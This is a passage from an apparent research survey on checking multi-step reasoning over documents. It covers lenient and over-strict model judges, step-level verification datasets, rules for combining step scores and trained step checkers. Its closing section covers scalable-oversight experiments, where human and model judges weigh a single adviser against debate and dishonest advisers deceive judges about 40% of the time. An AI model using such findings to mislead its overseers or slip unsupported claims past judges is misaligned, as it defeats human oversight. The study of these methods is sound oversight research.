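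The largest of the four, a 26-billion-parameter model, flagged 29% of solutions containing an invented fact but only 5% of those with a deleted step. An invented fact appears in the text, but to notice a deleted step, the judge has to work out what the full derivation should have been, which human judges can also fail to do.

A judge may also miss a gap when the chain supplies something usable in its place. In one of Madiraju's examples, a problem gives no prices. When a model was told that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for a total in dollars, it replied that the problem contained no financial information. When it was told instead that Jones sells each item for $3, it calculated $42 without mentioning that the price wasn't in the original problem. Usable additions like this reduced objections by 8 to 30 points across all four models. These models were answering questions, not judging chains,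 and it is often reasonable to accept a premise from the person asking. But if judges behave similarly, step 3 could lead them to miss the gap because it gives them what they need to continue to step 5.

### Judges that are too strict

In other experiments, judges rejected good reasoning. Wu and colleagues describe a step that combines three premises: one of two conditions must hold, the first rules out infection, and so does the second. The step concludes that there is no infection. Prover9 confirmed that this was valid, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as the judge, rejected the step, apparently because it combined too much at once.

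*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 300 real claims, with a fixed set of passages for each. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the right verdict on 186 claims, and the 27-billion-parameter version on only 156. The larger model answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, and the smaller one on 93. On the claims each model did decide, the larger was right slightly more often (81% against 75%).

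One of their cases closely resembles the Anna Berg problem. The claim is that two named men received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The relevant passage describes the incident and the sentence but doesn't name the men. The smaller judge called this "a minor gap" and accepted the claim. The larger one left it undecided because nothing connected the names to the event. The answer key marks the claim as supported, so the larger judge lost a point, even though it was right under a strict definition of support. Some of its 30-claim deficit may therefore reflect a lenient answer key more than poor judgement, although it also used a prompt that the team had developed for the smaller model.

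Even so, both judges decided some claims after Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant passages and left only ones written for other claims. The smaller judge decided 43 of the 300 claims and the larger one 21, and most of those verdicts matched the answer key. The judges may have used memorized facts, or some of the remaining passages may have been relevant.

Outside knowledge can also make judges too strict. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) used model judges to decide which claims another model should learn. The judges rejected true claims that came without a source, and they rejected some updates that a source did support because they relied on the old fact. Judges are also too strict when they mark a claim as refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. *LLMpedia* (2026) had to give its judge an explicit rule with three worked examples to prevent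 this.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested more recent judges on whole pieces of written reasoning. GPT-5.4 assessed cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then checked whether each assessment contained the four steps that the court's method requires. When GPT-5.4 had no guidance on the method, the students found 96% of the steps and the models 92%. The models also rated the steps slightly less thorough than the students did. They scored consistently but agreed only weakly with the students. These results show no sign of leniency, but nearly all the steps were present, so the judges had few gaps to miss. It is also easier to check whether a step is present than whether the evidence supports it.

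### What prompts and stronger judges change

Some of the disagreement about strictness comes from the judges' instructions, which can define support differently. *RankJudge* (2026) tells its judge to count "reasonable inferences or synthesis across multiple context statements" as grounded. This rule is sensible for bridging steps in general, but a judge following it could pass step 3 of the Anna Berg chain as a reasonable inference. A judge told to require evidence for every important part of a claim should reject that step.

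Better instructions can make model judges more accurate. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), which checks whether models' answers about audio recordings are grounded, brought its judge closer to human verdicts mainly by adding guidance for each question and refining the prompt. Web search made little difference. Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for each complaint. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge found almost as many real errors as before.

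But instructions have limits. Lee and colleagues tried detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and none solved the problem of judges overriding the reference. When Madiraju told one small model to label each question as answerable, unclear or faulty before responding, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and it recognised fewer of the contradictory ones. Making the judge list the evidence first doesn't guarantee a verdict consistent with that evidence either. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined cases where judges gave a one-sided verdict on a claim with evidence on both sides. In most of these cases, the judge's own list included the evidence against its verdict.

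The effect of a stronger judge depends on the kind of gap.

| What the test measured | Smaller or older judge | Larger or newer judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the reference contradicts the judge's knowledge, science questions (Lee and colleagues) | GPT-4o: 50% | GPT-5: 95% |
| Step verdicts that agree with people (Wu and colleagues) | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp: 77% | DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning: 87% |
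| Claims decided without the relevant evidence (Pavlíček and colleagues) | Qwen 3.5 9B: 14% | Qwen 3.5 27B: 7% |
| Solutions passed despite a deleted step (Madiraju) | Gemma-4-E2B: 78% | Gemma-4-26B: 95% |

The clearest gain is in setting aside outside knowledge, and it seems to come more from reasoning than from size. Lee and colleagues found no steady improvement with size, but the reasoning version of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 85% on the test in the first row, while the version without reasoning scored 49%. No judge, however strong, can recover a document it hasn't seen. For deleted steps, the only direct comparison uses small and mid-sized models, so we can infer little from it about the leading models of late 2026.

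The most relevant test of a late-2026 model is in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026). Do Rosario and Atef, who work for CustomGPT.ai, gave GPT-6 Astra 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, each with its document, and told it to judge only from that evidence. A claim that was true but didn't follow from the document counted as unsupported. GPT-6 Astra passed 28 of the 198 unsupported claims (14.1%). A much cheaper classifier had almost the same balanced accuracy (73% against 74%) but passed 23.2%, so balanced accuracy alone is a poor guide to how often a judge passes unsupported claims.

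GPT-6 Astra was more often too strict than too lenient. It passed 14.1% of the unsupported claims, while the published counts imply that it rejected about 27% of the supported ones. The 14.1% may still understate how often it passes claims that are true but unsupported, because the 198 unsupported claims include some that the document contradicts, which are probably easier to catch. Each verdict also concerned only one claim and one document. In a full chain, the judge has to find the weak step itself, and the bridging steps draw on several documents at once.

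More reasoning might have helped, but GPT-6 Astra did very little in this test. At the low effort setting, it used no reasoning on 407 of the 495 claims. At the high setting, its median reasoning was still only 21 tokens, and it passed 13.1% of the unsupported claims, two fewer claims than at the low setting. The prompt had told it not to include any reasoning in its reply.

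## Checking each step against the documents

With step-level verification, the judge doesn't have to search for the weak step. But someone has to prepare the steps, and careless preparation can hide a gap just as smooth prose can. The usual procedure is to split the chain into steps, rewrite each one so that it makes sense on its own, label it, fetch evidence, test the step against that evidence, test whether it follows from earlier steps, and combine the verdicts.

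Jacovi and colleagues had human annotators follow this procedure to build REVEAL, a dataset of labelled steps. It contains 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps, and five annotators judged each step. A quarter of the questions are two-hop questions from MuSiQue. The rest are yes/no questions on general knowledge, questions about whether a sentence on sport is plausible, and estimates such as how much water a school uses in a week. The models had answered from memory, and the team fetched evidence from Wikipedia afterwards, so REVEAL is better for testing verifiers than for measuring how faithfully models read documents.

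### Preparing the steps

Jacovi and colleagues used a program to split the chains into sentences and treated each sentence as a step. This works badly when a sentence makes two claims. One step was that a windmill dunk belongs to basketball, not hockey. The evidence supported the claim about basketball but contained nothing about hockey, so the whole step counted as unsupported. Kwon and colleagues' system, SAFE, avoids this problem by making every step a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Halden Bridge, designed by, Anna Berg), which can express only one claim.

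Finer splitting catches more errors but can also reject more good claims. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested their company's commercial fact-checker, which breaks claims into parts and has several models check each part. It caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries of news articles, while one of its models, reading each summary whole, caught 21. Many of the extra catches came from reading one sentence at a time. But the product accepted only 71% of supported claims from Wikipedia, compared with 88% for the single model, often rejecting a claim over a trivial missing detail. The product also combines the verdicts of several models, so splitting isn't the only difference between the two.

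The next task is to make each step understandable on its own. A checker can't verify "She studied at Norvik University" without knowing who "she" is. Jacovi and colleagues used a model that replaces pronouns with names, but it left "Brown is a basketball player" unchanged. The search then returned irrelevant evidence because the step didn't identify the player as Jaylen Brown. Full names can be ambiguous too. Annotators disagreed about "Westworld was directed by Jonathan Nolan" because the evidence concerned a television series and *Westworld* is also a film.

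In the Anna Berg example, the rewriting determines where the gap appears. If "she" becomes "Anna Berg", the step passes against Document B, and the repeated name hides the gap in step 3. If "she" becomes "Anna Berg, the designer of the Halden Bridge", the step fails because Document B doesn't mention the bridge. The longer version is safer, but it turns a source step into a bridging step, which the verifier should check against both documents.

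Each step then needs to be labeled as a fact or an inference, because the two need different tests. In REVEAL, about 59% of steps state a fact that needs a source, 40% draw an inference from the question or earlier steps, and 1% do both. A wrong label can let a false fact through. For example, if the verifier treats "Norvik University dates from 1911" as an inference, it may never compare the date with Document C.

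Of the models that Jacovi and colleagues tested, Google's PaLM 2 was the best at labelling steps, with a score of 64.1 out of 100. It may have separated facts from inferences quite well despite that low score, which was a macro-F1 and so gave each class equal weight, however rare. A model that never recognised the rare "both" steps couldn't score above 66.7, even if it labelled all the others perfectly.

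### Testing facts against evidence

For each factual step in REVEAL, the team retrieved three Wikipedia paragraphs, two by meaning and one by keywords. Annotators read them in turn and stopped when one fully supported or contradicted the step. They found full support for 43.8% of factual steps and no support for 38.6%. The rest had partial support or a contradiction. When there was support, it was usually in the first paragraph. The rate of support is low partly because the chosen questions include topics that Wikipedia barely covers, such as how much water a school uses.

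When a verifier lacks evidence, it can also search for more. Kwon and colleagues removed one necessary passage from each question and trained their checker to write a search query when the evidence was insufficient. Fetching three passages with that query raised average answer accuracy from 44.9% to 85.8%. The test covered three small models, with 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. The missing passage always existed, which isn't guaranteed in ordinary use.

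A model can take the wrong fact from the right passage. Gu (2026), in *SupportChain*, used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to build a question-answering system that ties the answer for each hop to a sentence quoted from a passage. In 33.2% of a set of MuSiQue questions, the system had the right passage for the first hop that failed but drew the wrong answer from it. The passage was missing in only 5.2%. At least 95% of the quotes appeared word for word in the cited passage, so checking that a quote is genuine would reveal few of these errors, and the verifier has to compare the answer with the quote.

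The comparison needs more verdicts than yes and no. REVEAL's annotators could choose full support, partial support, contradiction or no support. Difficulty telling partial support from no support played a part in 24% of the factual steps on which they failed to agree, and differences over what counts as general knowledge played a part in 26%. For example, some annotators took it for granted that a civil war happens within one country, while others wanted a source for it.

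Bridging steps cause a further problem, because reading one paragraph at a time can't show that two paragraphs together support a claim. Pavlíček and colleagues address this by instructing their judge to mark a passage as partial if it establishes only a premise that the claim needs, and to accept the claim only if the cited passages together establish all of it. For step 3 of the Anna Berg chain, Documents A and B would each be partial. Together they still don't show that the two women are the same person, so the step should fail.

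### Testing inferences

When annotators judged the inferences in REVEAL, they saw the question and the whole chain of reasoning, and took every stated fact as true. Jacovi and colleagues kept this task separate from checking facts because they thought the two interfere with each other. Different people could also do the two tasks in parallel.

The two tests can both miss the Anna Berg gap, because neither checks whether both documents concern the same woman. One remedy is to state the identity as a separate step, "the Anna Berg in Document B designed the Halden Bridge", and test it against the documents. Another is to give the verifier both documents when it tests the inference.

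The annotators often disagreed, even after three pilot rounds. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences. The 1,002 chains exclude another 224 (18% of those collected) because fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on a label for at least one step. For inferences in the excluded chains, the most common complications were calculations and units (42% of the disputed steps), unclear references (31%) and an invalid inference earlier in the chain (29%). The verifier scores below therefore come from the clearer cases.

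Labeling was also slow, taking 300 to 600 seconds per step. If that is the time for one annotator, five annotators together spent 25 to 50 minutes on each step. Only 200 of the 1,002 chains passed every test.

### How well models check steps

Jacovi and colleagues gave the same tasks to five models. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for good and bad steps, or for sound and flawed chains. For the last column, a program applied the weakest-link rule to each model's verdicts on single steps.

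| Model | Facts against a paragraph | Inferences from earlier steps | Chain, one verdict | Chain, from step verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 76.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| Flan-UL2 | 65.2 | 59.4 | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| T5, trained to compare texts | 88.4 | 47.3 | not tested | not tested |

Every model did worse on inferences than on facts, and one likely reason is training. There are large datasets for deciding whether a paragraph supports a sentence, and the T5 model, trained on several of them, beat a model nearly fifty times its size at checking facts. That training didn't help with inferences, where T5 came last. The verifier also has no passage to match an inference against, so it has to work out what the earlier steps imply and notice what they leave out.

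The general models also tended to call inferences correct. Their F1 was at least 85 on valid inferences but between 32 and 65 on invalid ones. The prompt for this test contained only the earlier steps, while the annotators could also use the question. This difference may have lowered the models' scores. Unreliable labels probably explain little of the gap, since the annotators agreed almost as well on inferences as on facts.

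All four models judged chains better when their verdicts on individual steps were combined than when they gave a single verdict on the whole chain. This is direct evidence for checking steps, but the mix of chains favoured that method. About 80% of the chains were flawed, which helps a rule that rejects a chain if any step fails. A program that rejected every chain would score 44, higher than three of the four models scored with a single verdict. For Flan-PaLM, using step verdicts raised F1 on flawed chains from 39 to 84 but lowered it on sound chains from 40 to 32. PaLM 2 and GPT-3 improved on both.

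Newer models are much better at the factual part. Hobbs and Hinson list the leading systems on LLM-AggreFact as of mid-November 2026. These systems reach a balanced accuracy of 89% to 92% on the benchmark's 1,710 claims from REVEAL, and some are open models with 9 to 27 billion parameters. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) had already reported scores from 86 for Llama 3.1 8B to 98 for a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-32B, though perhaps not on the same scale. REVEAL's labels are public, so some of these models may have been trained on them.

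For inferences, the best recent scores come from a different dataset, *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026). *GRACE* gave ten models the documents before they answered, so a step can't lack support merely because a later search failed. People then labelled 2,044 steps in 437 chains. They agreed much more than REVEAL's annotators did, with a kappa of 0.82, even though the team had chosen chains on which three model judges disagreed. The annotators had only two labels and could first exclude unsuitable chains. Of the unsound chains, meaning those with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still ended in the right answer. This share is g.

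Half of the dataset uses multi-hop questions over Wikipedia passages, and the other half logic questions from exams. As a verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 of about 79 on the multi-hop chains and 84 on the exam chains. GPT-5.4 scored about 81 and 76, and the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 59 and 40. Inferences still seem harder for small models to check, but not consistently for large ones. The comparison is rough because each exam question comes with one short passage, while a multi-hop question comes with many. The strongest models of late 2026 came out after this test.

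Pham and colleagues also compared having the verifier label all the steps in a chain at once with having it label one step at a time, given the earlier steps as context. Gemma-4-31B did better with all the steps at once (77.5 against 67.3), and Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better with one at a time (75.6 against 74.6). Giving the models a list of error types helped both by 6 to 9 points. Part of the benefit of checking steps may therefore come from having to give a verdict on each one and knowing what errors to look for. But both set-ups supplied all the documents, so the experiment doesn't test whether showing only the evidence a step needs would help.

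### Combining the verdicts

Even an accurate verifier often misjudges whole chains. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of good steps and accepts 20% of bad ones. These rates are realistic for factual steps, since one of the commercial models Hobbs and Hinson used rejected 4.8% of the supported claims from REVEAL and accepted 19.2% of the unsupported ones.

Under the weakest-link rule, a sound chain of eight steps passes only if the verifier accepts all eight:

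P(pass | sound) = 0.95^8 ≈ 0.66

So the rule rejects about 34% of sound chains. A chain with one bad step passes only if the verifier misses that step and accepts the other seven:

P(pass | one bad step) = 0.20 × 0.95^7 ≈ 0.14

| Steps in the chain | Sound chains rejected | Chains with one bad step passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 4 | 19% | 17% |
| 8 | 34% | 14% |
| 16 | 56% | 9% |

Longer chains pass less often, whether or not they are sound, but a pass is equally strong evidence of soundness at any length. A sound chain is 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, times as likely to pass as a chain of the same length with one bad step, because the other steps affect both equally. At these error rates, a pass from the step checker is stronger evidence than a right answer to an easily guessed question (a factor of about 3 in the earlier example), but much weaker evidence than a right answer that unsound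 chains rarely reach (a factor of 48).

A rejection is weaker evidence of a bad step when the chain is longer. With two steps, the verifier is about eight times as likely to reject a chain with one bad step as a sound chain. With sixteen steps, it is only 1.6 times as likely. To reject only 5% of sound eight-step chains, the verifier could reject only about 0.6% of good steps. Splitting the reasoning into smaller steps therefore has limited benefit, because going from four steps to eight raises the share of sound chains rejected from 19% to 34%, unless the simpler steps are easier to judge.

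The results are worse on harder documents. Averaged over all eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact, the same commercial model rejected 10.9% of supported claims and accepted 33.4% of unsupported ones. At those rates, the weakest-link rule would reject 60% of sound eight-step chains and pass 15% of eight-step chains with one bad step.

All these calculations assume that the verifier's mistakes on different steps are independent. They probably aren't, because the same model reads the same names and documents each time. If it wrongly rejects good steps mostly in chains with unusual wording, it will often reject several in one chain, and fewer than 34% of sound chains will fail. Missed errors can also be correlated. Step 5 of the Anna Berg chain depends on step 3, so it is unsupported too. If mistakes were independent, only 3% of chains with two bad steps out of eight would pass. But a verifier that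 accepts step 3 will very likely accept step 5, so the true figure is probably closer to 14%.

Many verifiers give each step a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Researchers must then choose how to combine the scores, mostly to pick the best of several solutions or to reward a model in training. According to *Stop Summation* (2025), earlier work typically took the lowest score, the weakest-link rule. *VersaPRM* (2025) also considered the average and the score of the last step. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes multiplying the scores. The product and the minimum can rank chains differently when scores are graded, but they are the same for yes/no verdicts because a single zero makes both zero.

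| Rule | Eight steps at 0.90 | Seven steps at 0.99, one at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The chain on the left scores higher under the minimum, and the one on the right scores higher under the other rules. If the scores are accurate probabilities and the steps are independent, the product is the probability that every step is supported. If the steps aren't independent, this probability still can't exceed the minimum or fall below 1 minus the sum of each step's chance of being unsupported. It lies between 0.20 and 0.90 for the chain on the left, and between 0.53 and 0.60 for the one on the right. So the minimum is an optimistic estimate for long chains with many small doubts, while the product gives these chains lower scores because of their length.

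The geometric mean removes that penalty by taking the eighth root of an eight-step product. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) uses it as a milder alternative to the minimum, on the grounds that one low score doesn't always make a chain wrong. Both the geometric mean and the average are too mild for checking support, because seven well-supported steps don't help establish the eighth. With the minimum, a supervisor can also see which step to look at.

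### Checking steps as the model writes them

Once a chain is finished, a checker can only accept or reject it. Kwon and colleagues check each step before the model writes the next one, so the model can correct an error before building on it. Early correction matters because 59% of the errors their checker found were in the first three steps.

At each turn, the answering model proposes one step. The checker gets the question, the passages, the earlier steps and the new one. It looks first for structural errors, such as repeating a step or going off topic, then for facts the passages don't support, and then for invalid inferences. At the end, it checks that the final answer fits the reasoning. It returns an error type, a diagnosis and guidance on what to do next. If the step fails, the model can try again up to three times, and a chain can have up to ten steps.

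In one example, the question is whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The model stated that Lake Eden was in New York, citing a passage about a place there called Eden. The checker pointed to another passage that puts Lake Eden in Alberta and told the model to correct the step. The Anna Berg problem is similar but harder, because nothing in Documents A, B and C shows that the two Anna Bergs are different women.

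Triples might even make that case harder. When Kwon and colleagues built the data for their checker, they merged different names for the same thing, such as "USA" and "United States". A graph with a single entry for "Anna Berg" would connect the bridge to Norvik with no visible gap. Their method did separate Lorenzo Costa the Elder from Lorenzo Costa the Younger, but those names differ.

Kwon and colleagues trained the checker on about 11,500 examples of good and bad steps. They tested it with five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop benchmarks. They had first removed questions for which they couldn't find a complete path through the passages. They then ran a smaller test with two stronger models. The figures are the percentages of answers that a model judge marked correct.

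| Answering model | No checking | Model checks itself | Separate trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five open models | 76.7 | 75.2 | 85.6 |
| The same answers, assessed by a second judge | 73.2 | 69.6 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.0 | 82.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

The checker's average gain over no checking was 8.8 points before rounding, and Llama 3.1 8B accounts for much of that. If the checker is compared with whichever worked better for each model, self-checking or no checking, the average gain is 7.3 points. The gain was largest on MuSiQue, at 11.7 points. The two stronger models each gained about 3 points, or nine or ten more right answers out of 300. GPT-5.4 mini did slightly worse on MuSiQue with the checker. So it isn't clear how much a small checker would help the leading models.

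These results measure how often the answers were right, not how often the reasoning was sound. Kwon and colleagues don't report how often the steps that their checker accepted were fully supported. Some of the gain may also come from the checker helping to solve the question. Besides pointing out errors, its guidance tells the model what to look for next, even after a correct step. With Gemma 3 12B, guidance without a diagnosis gave 85.5% right answers, and a diagnosis without guidance gave 81.9%. The five open models scored between 67% and 81% without checking and between 84% and 86% with it, which suggests that the checker contributed substantially to solving the questions.

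Accuracy also depended on the quality of the training labels. When Kwon and colleagues added 5,300 examples from questions without a complete path through the passages, average accuracy fell by 2.6 points. They think the checker learned from these examples to approve unsupported steps.

### Self-checking and external checking

Letting models check their own steps lowered their average accuracy slightly, from 76.7% to 75.2%. Four of the five open models lost between 3 and 6 points, while Llama 3.1 8B gained almost 8. But by the second judge's scores, all five models did worse, and Llama lost almost 8 points. The true average drop may therefore be larger than 1.5 points.

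The examples suggest that self-checking can fail in two ways. A model can repeat its own misreading, as in the Lake Eden question, where the self-check passed the step that placed the lake in New York. It can also reject useful work. One question asked for the 1900 population of Arizona's second-largest city. That city is Tucson, and a passage gave its population as 7,531. The model confused Tucson with Phoenix, its self-check output an instruction to find the population of Phoenix, first in the passages and then in outside sources, and it answered 10,611.

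The external checker had been trained for the task and the models checking themselves had not, so this doesn't prove that a checker has to be a separate model. Qwen3-8B got 77.5% of the answers right when it checked itself and 86.3% with the trained checker, which also started out as Qwen3-8B. The difference could come from the training, the separation or both, because the experiment didn't test an untrained second model as a checker or an answering model with the same training.

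Self-checking can also help when a model uses it to choose between chains instead of rewriting them. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* had Falcon-40B, an older open model, write 40 chains for each question and check its own steps for relevance and consistency. For mathematics, a program also checked the calculations extracted from each chain. Each chain's score combined these checks with a measure of how predictable its text was to the model. On school mathematics problems, picking the chain with the best score gave the right answer 46% of the time, compared with 41% for picking the most predictable chain. On StrategyQA, the yes/no questions that REVEAL also uses, adding the self-checks lowered accuracy from 61% to 57%. The program could catch wrong calculations, but the model had no documents to check its facts against on the general-knowledge questions.

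## Human judges who see one step at a time

Most of the verifiers described so far were models, but people can also check one step at a time. Ought tested this in an experiment published in January 2020, using arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. If these judges can together evaluate an argument that none of them has seen in full, a supervisor could divide a long argument among many people, and nobody would have to read all the documents.

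### Claim trees about film reviews

For each argument, a member of Ought's staff read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert review and wrote a claim about it, true or false, with no more than a 10% chance of being wrong about which it was. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The same person then built the best case for the claim, whether true or false, as a tree with the claim at the top, subclaims supporting it, and quotes from the review supporting each subclaim. A second person who had read the review added quotes meant to undermine each step. These rebuttals could contain only about 200 characters of quotation, with no explanation.

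Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. The second task resembles judging a bridging step, except that all the evidence comes from one document.

At least four people judged each step. Ought took the estimate at a chosen percentile and passed the step if that estimate exceeded a threshold. The 50th percentile gives the median judge's estimate, and the 1st gives practically the most sceptical judge's. Under the weakest-link rule, a claim counted as true only if every step passed.

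The analysis covered 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. The full trees had 207 steps in total, or about four each. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, including some on two simpler versions of each tree. In the simplest version, judges saw only the claim, and their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, so they had little idea of the answer beforehand.

The table shows results for the full trees under four settings. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted.

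| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted, of 24 | False claims accepted, of 25 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| 1st | 29% | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 25th | 50% | 12 | 8 or 9 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 50th | 75% | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

Ought found the first row by searching the data for the highest recall with a precision above 0.80, so 0.91 is a best case. It also rests on only 11 accepted claims. Even without the search, the 95% confidence interval would run from 59% to almost 100%. In the first row a true claim was ten times as likely to pass as a false one, but in the third only about one and a half times as likely. (The published precision for the third row implies eight false claims, while Ought's error analysis lists nine.)

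The strict percentile probably did better because the judges were credulous. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even those the tree's author thought false, so one very low estimate was more informative than the average. But a larger panel would reject more claims at the same setting, including true ones, because each extra judge adds another chance of a low estimate.

The experiment doesn't show that subclaims helped. With quotes attached directly to the main claim, the best settings gave a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.36, which is too close to the results in the first row to show a difference between the two formats. The judges of full trees also sometimes saw more text.

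### Missing evidence that judges overlooked

Ought studied the errors at the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. For eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges did not notice that key evidence was missing. Eight of the nine also contained a step that Ought considered too complex.

One false claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. It had four subclaims:

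- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

All four subclaims can be true while the claim is false. The first three establish that the film is political and the fourth that the reviewer is glad it is spreading, but none gives the reviewer's reason for being glad. According to Ought, the reviewer was pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history was reaching people. The subclaims mention politics so often that a reader easily assumes the reason is political, much as model judges fill in missing premises.

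The rebuttal couldn't point this out because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review. "Nothing here shows that the reviewer welcomed the politics" would have been enough, but no sentence in the review says that. Ought proposed breaking complex steps into simpler ones and letting people write rebuttals in their own words, but had not tested either change.

### Quotes that mislead without the rest of the text

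In other trees the evidence was there, but it was misleading out of context. Ought describes the problem with two probabilities. Let S be a false claim, q a short quote that seems to support it and t the whole review. Then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A judge who sees only the quotes supporting a claim may reasonably believe it when someone who has read the whole review would reasonably reject it. For example, one claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Other parts of the review suggest that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. For instance, one of the activists has graduated from college.

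A careful judge can't solve this problem, because the judge's estimate is right for the evidence supplied. The person who writes the rebuttal may not be able to solve it either. Suppose three remarks in different parts of the review together lower the probability of a claim from 0.6 to 0.1, which cuts the odds by a factor of 13.5. If each remark independently cuts the odds by a factor of 2.4, a rebuttal with space for only one of them leaves the probability at 0.38. Ought found that a quote of about 300 characters would sometimes have been enough, but in other cases the relevant context was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

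Losing the context also led judges to reject true claims. They rejected 12 of the 24 at this setting, and in six cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. In one review, a paragraph describes how a woman called Ruth puts up with one small cruelty after another until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole shows that the critic likes the film, but no single sentence does, so there is nothing short to quote. Mistakes by the people who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the twelve rejections, so lost context does not account for all of them.

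### Judges who hear both sides

Debate is another way to help a judge who can't read the whole text. Two people or models who know the text argue for opposing answers, and the judge picks one. If one debater uses a misleading quote, the other has a reason to supply the missing context and can explain why it matters.

The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave 194 people 90 seconds with a long story and asked them to choose between two answers to a question about it. Quotes from the story made the judges more accurate, but adding a written argument for each answer didn't. The two writers hadn't responded to each other, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) the team added counter-arguments and allowed more time,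 but this made no significant difference either.

Debate did better when the judges couldn't open the story at all. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, most from a university debate team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used models as debaters. Both experiments compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time, and both used a program to confirm that quotes were genuine. The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer.

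| Experiment | What judges could read besides the arguments | No arguments | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Quotes, and the story for 90 seconds | 72–74% | not tested | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Quotes, and the story for up to 5 minutes | 75% | not tested | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | Quotes only | near 50% | 74% | 84% |
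| Khan and colleagues | Quotes only | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The judges in the first two rows could look things up themselves and did fairly well without arguments, so debate could help them less. The later debates also ran for more rounds, and the experiments don't show which difference mattered more.

The single adviser most closely matches a system that writes one chain and chooses all its own quotes. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. When a judge with one adviser reached a wrong verdict, it was most often (52% of cases) because the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, an opponent can present that evidence, but the honest debater had left out important evidence in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict.

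*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks, with models as judges. Debate beat the single adviser on every type of task, but it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly when no article was hidden from the judge. On tasks with an article, judges who read it did better than judges who were shown a debate about it. For reasoning over documents, this suggests giving the judge the source whenever it is short enough to read.

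More recent experiments with people have found smaller gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate but fell from 51% to 49% with a single adviser. Starting accuracy was low because about half the judges held a mistaken general belief about the topic, but even 58% is only 8 percentage points better than guessing between two answers.

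Carro and colleagues also compared ways to combine several judges' verdicts. When they weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Judges did no better after discussing the question as a group following the debate. These results favour Ought's practice of collecting separate estimates, although Ought's best setting gave the most weight to the most sceptical judge rather than the most confident one.

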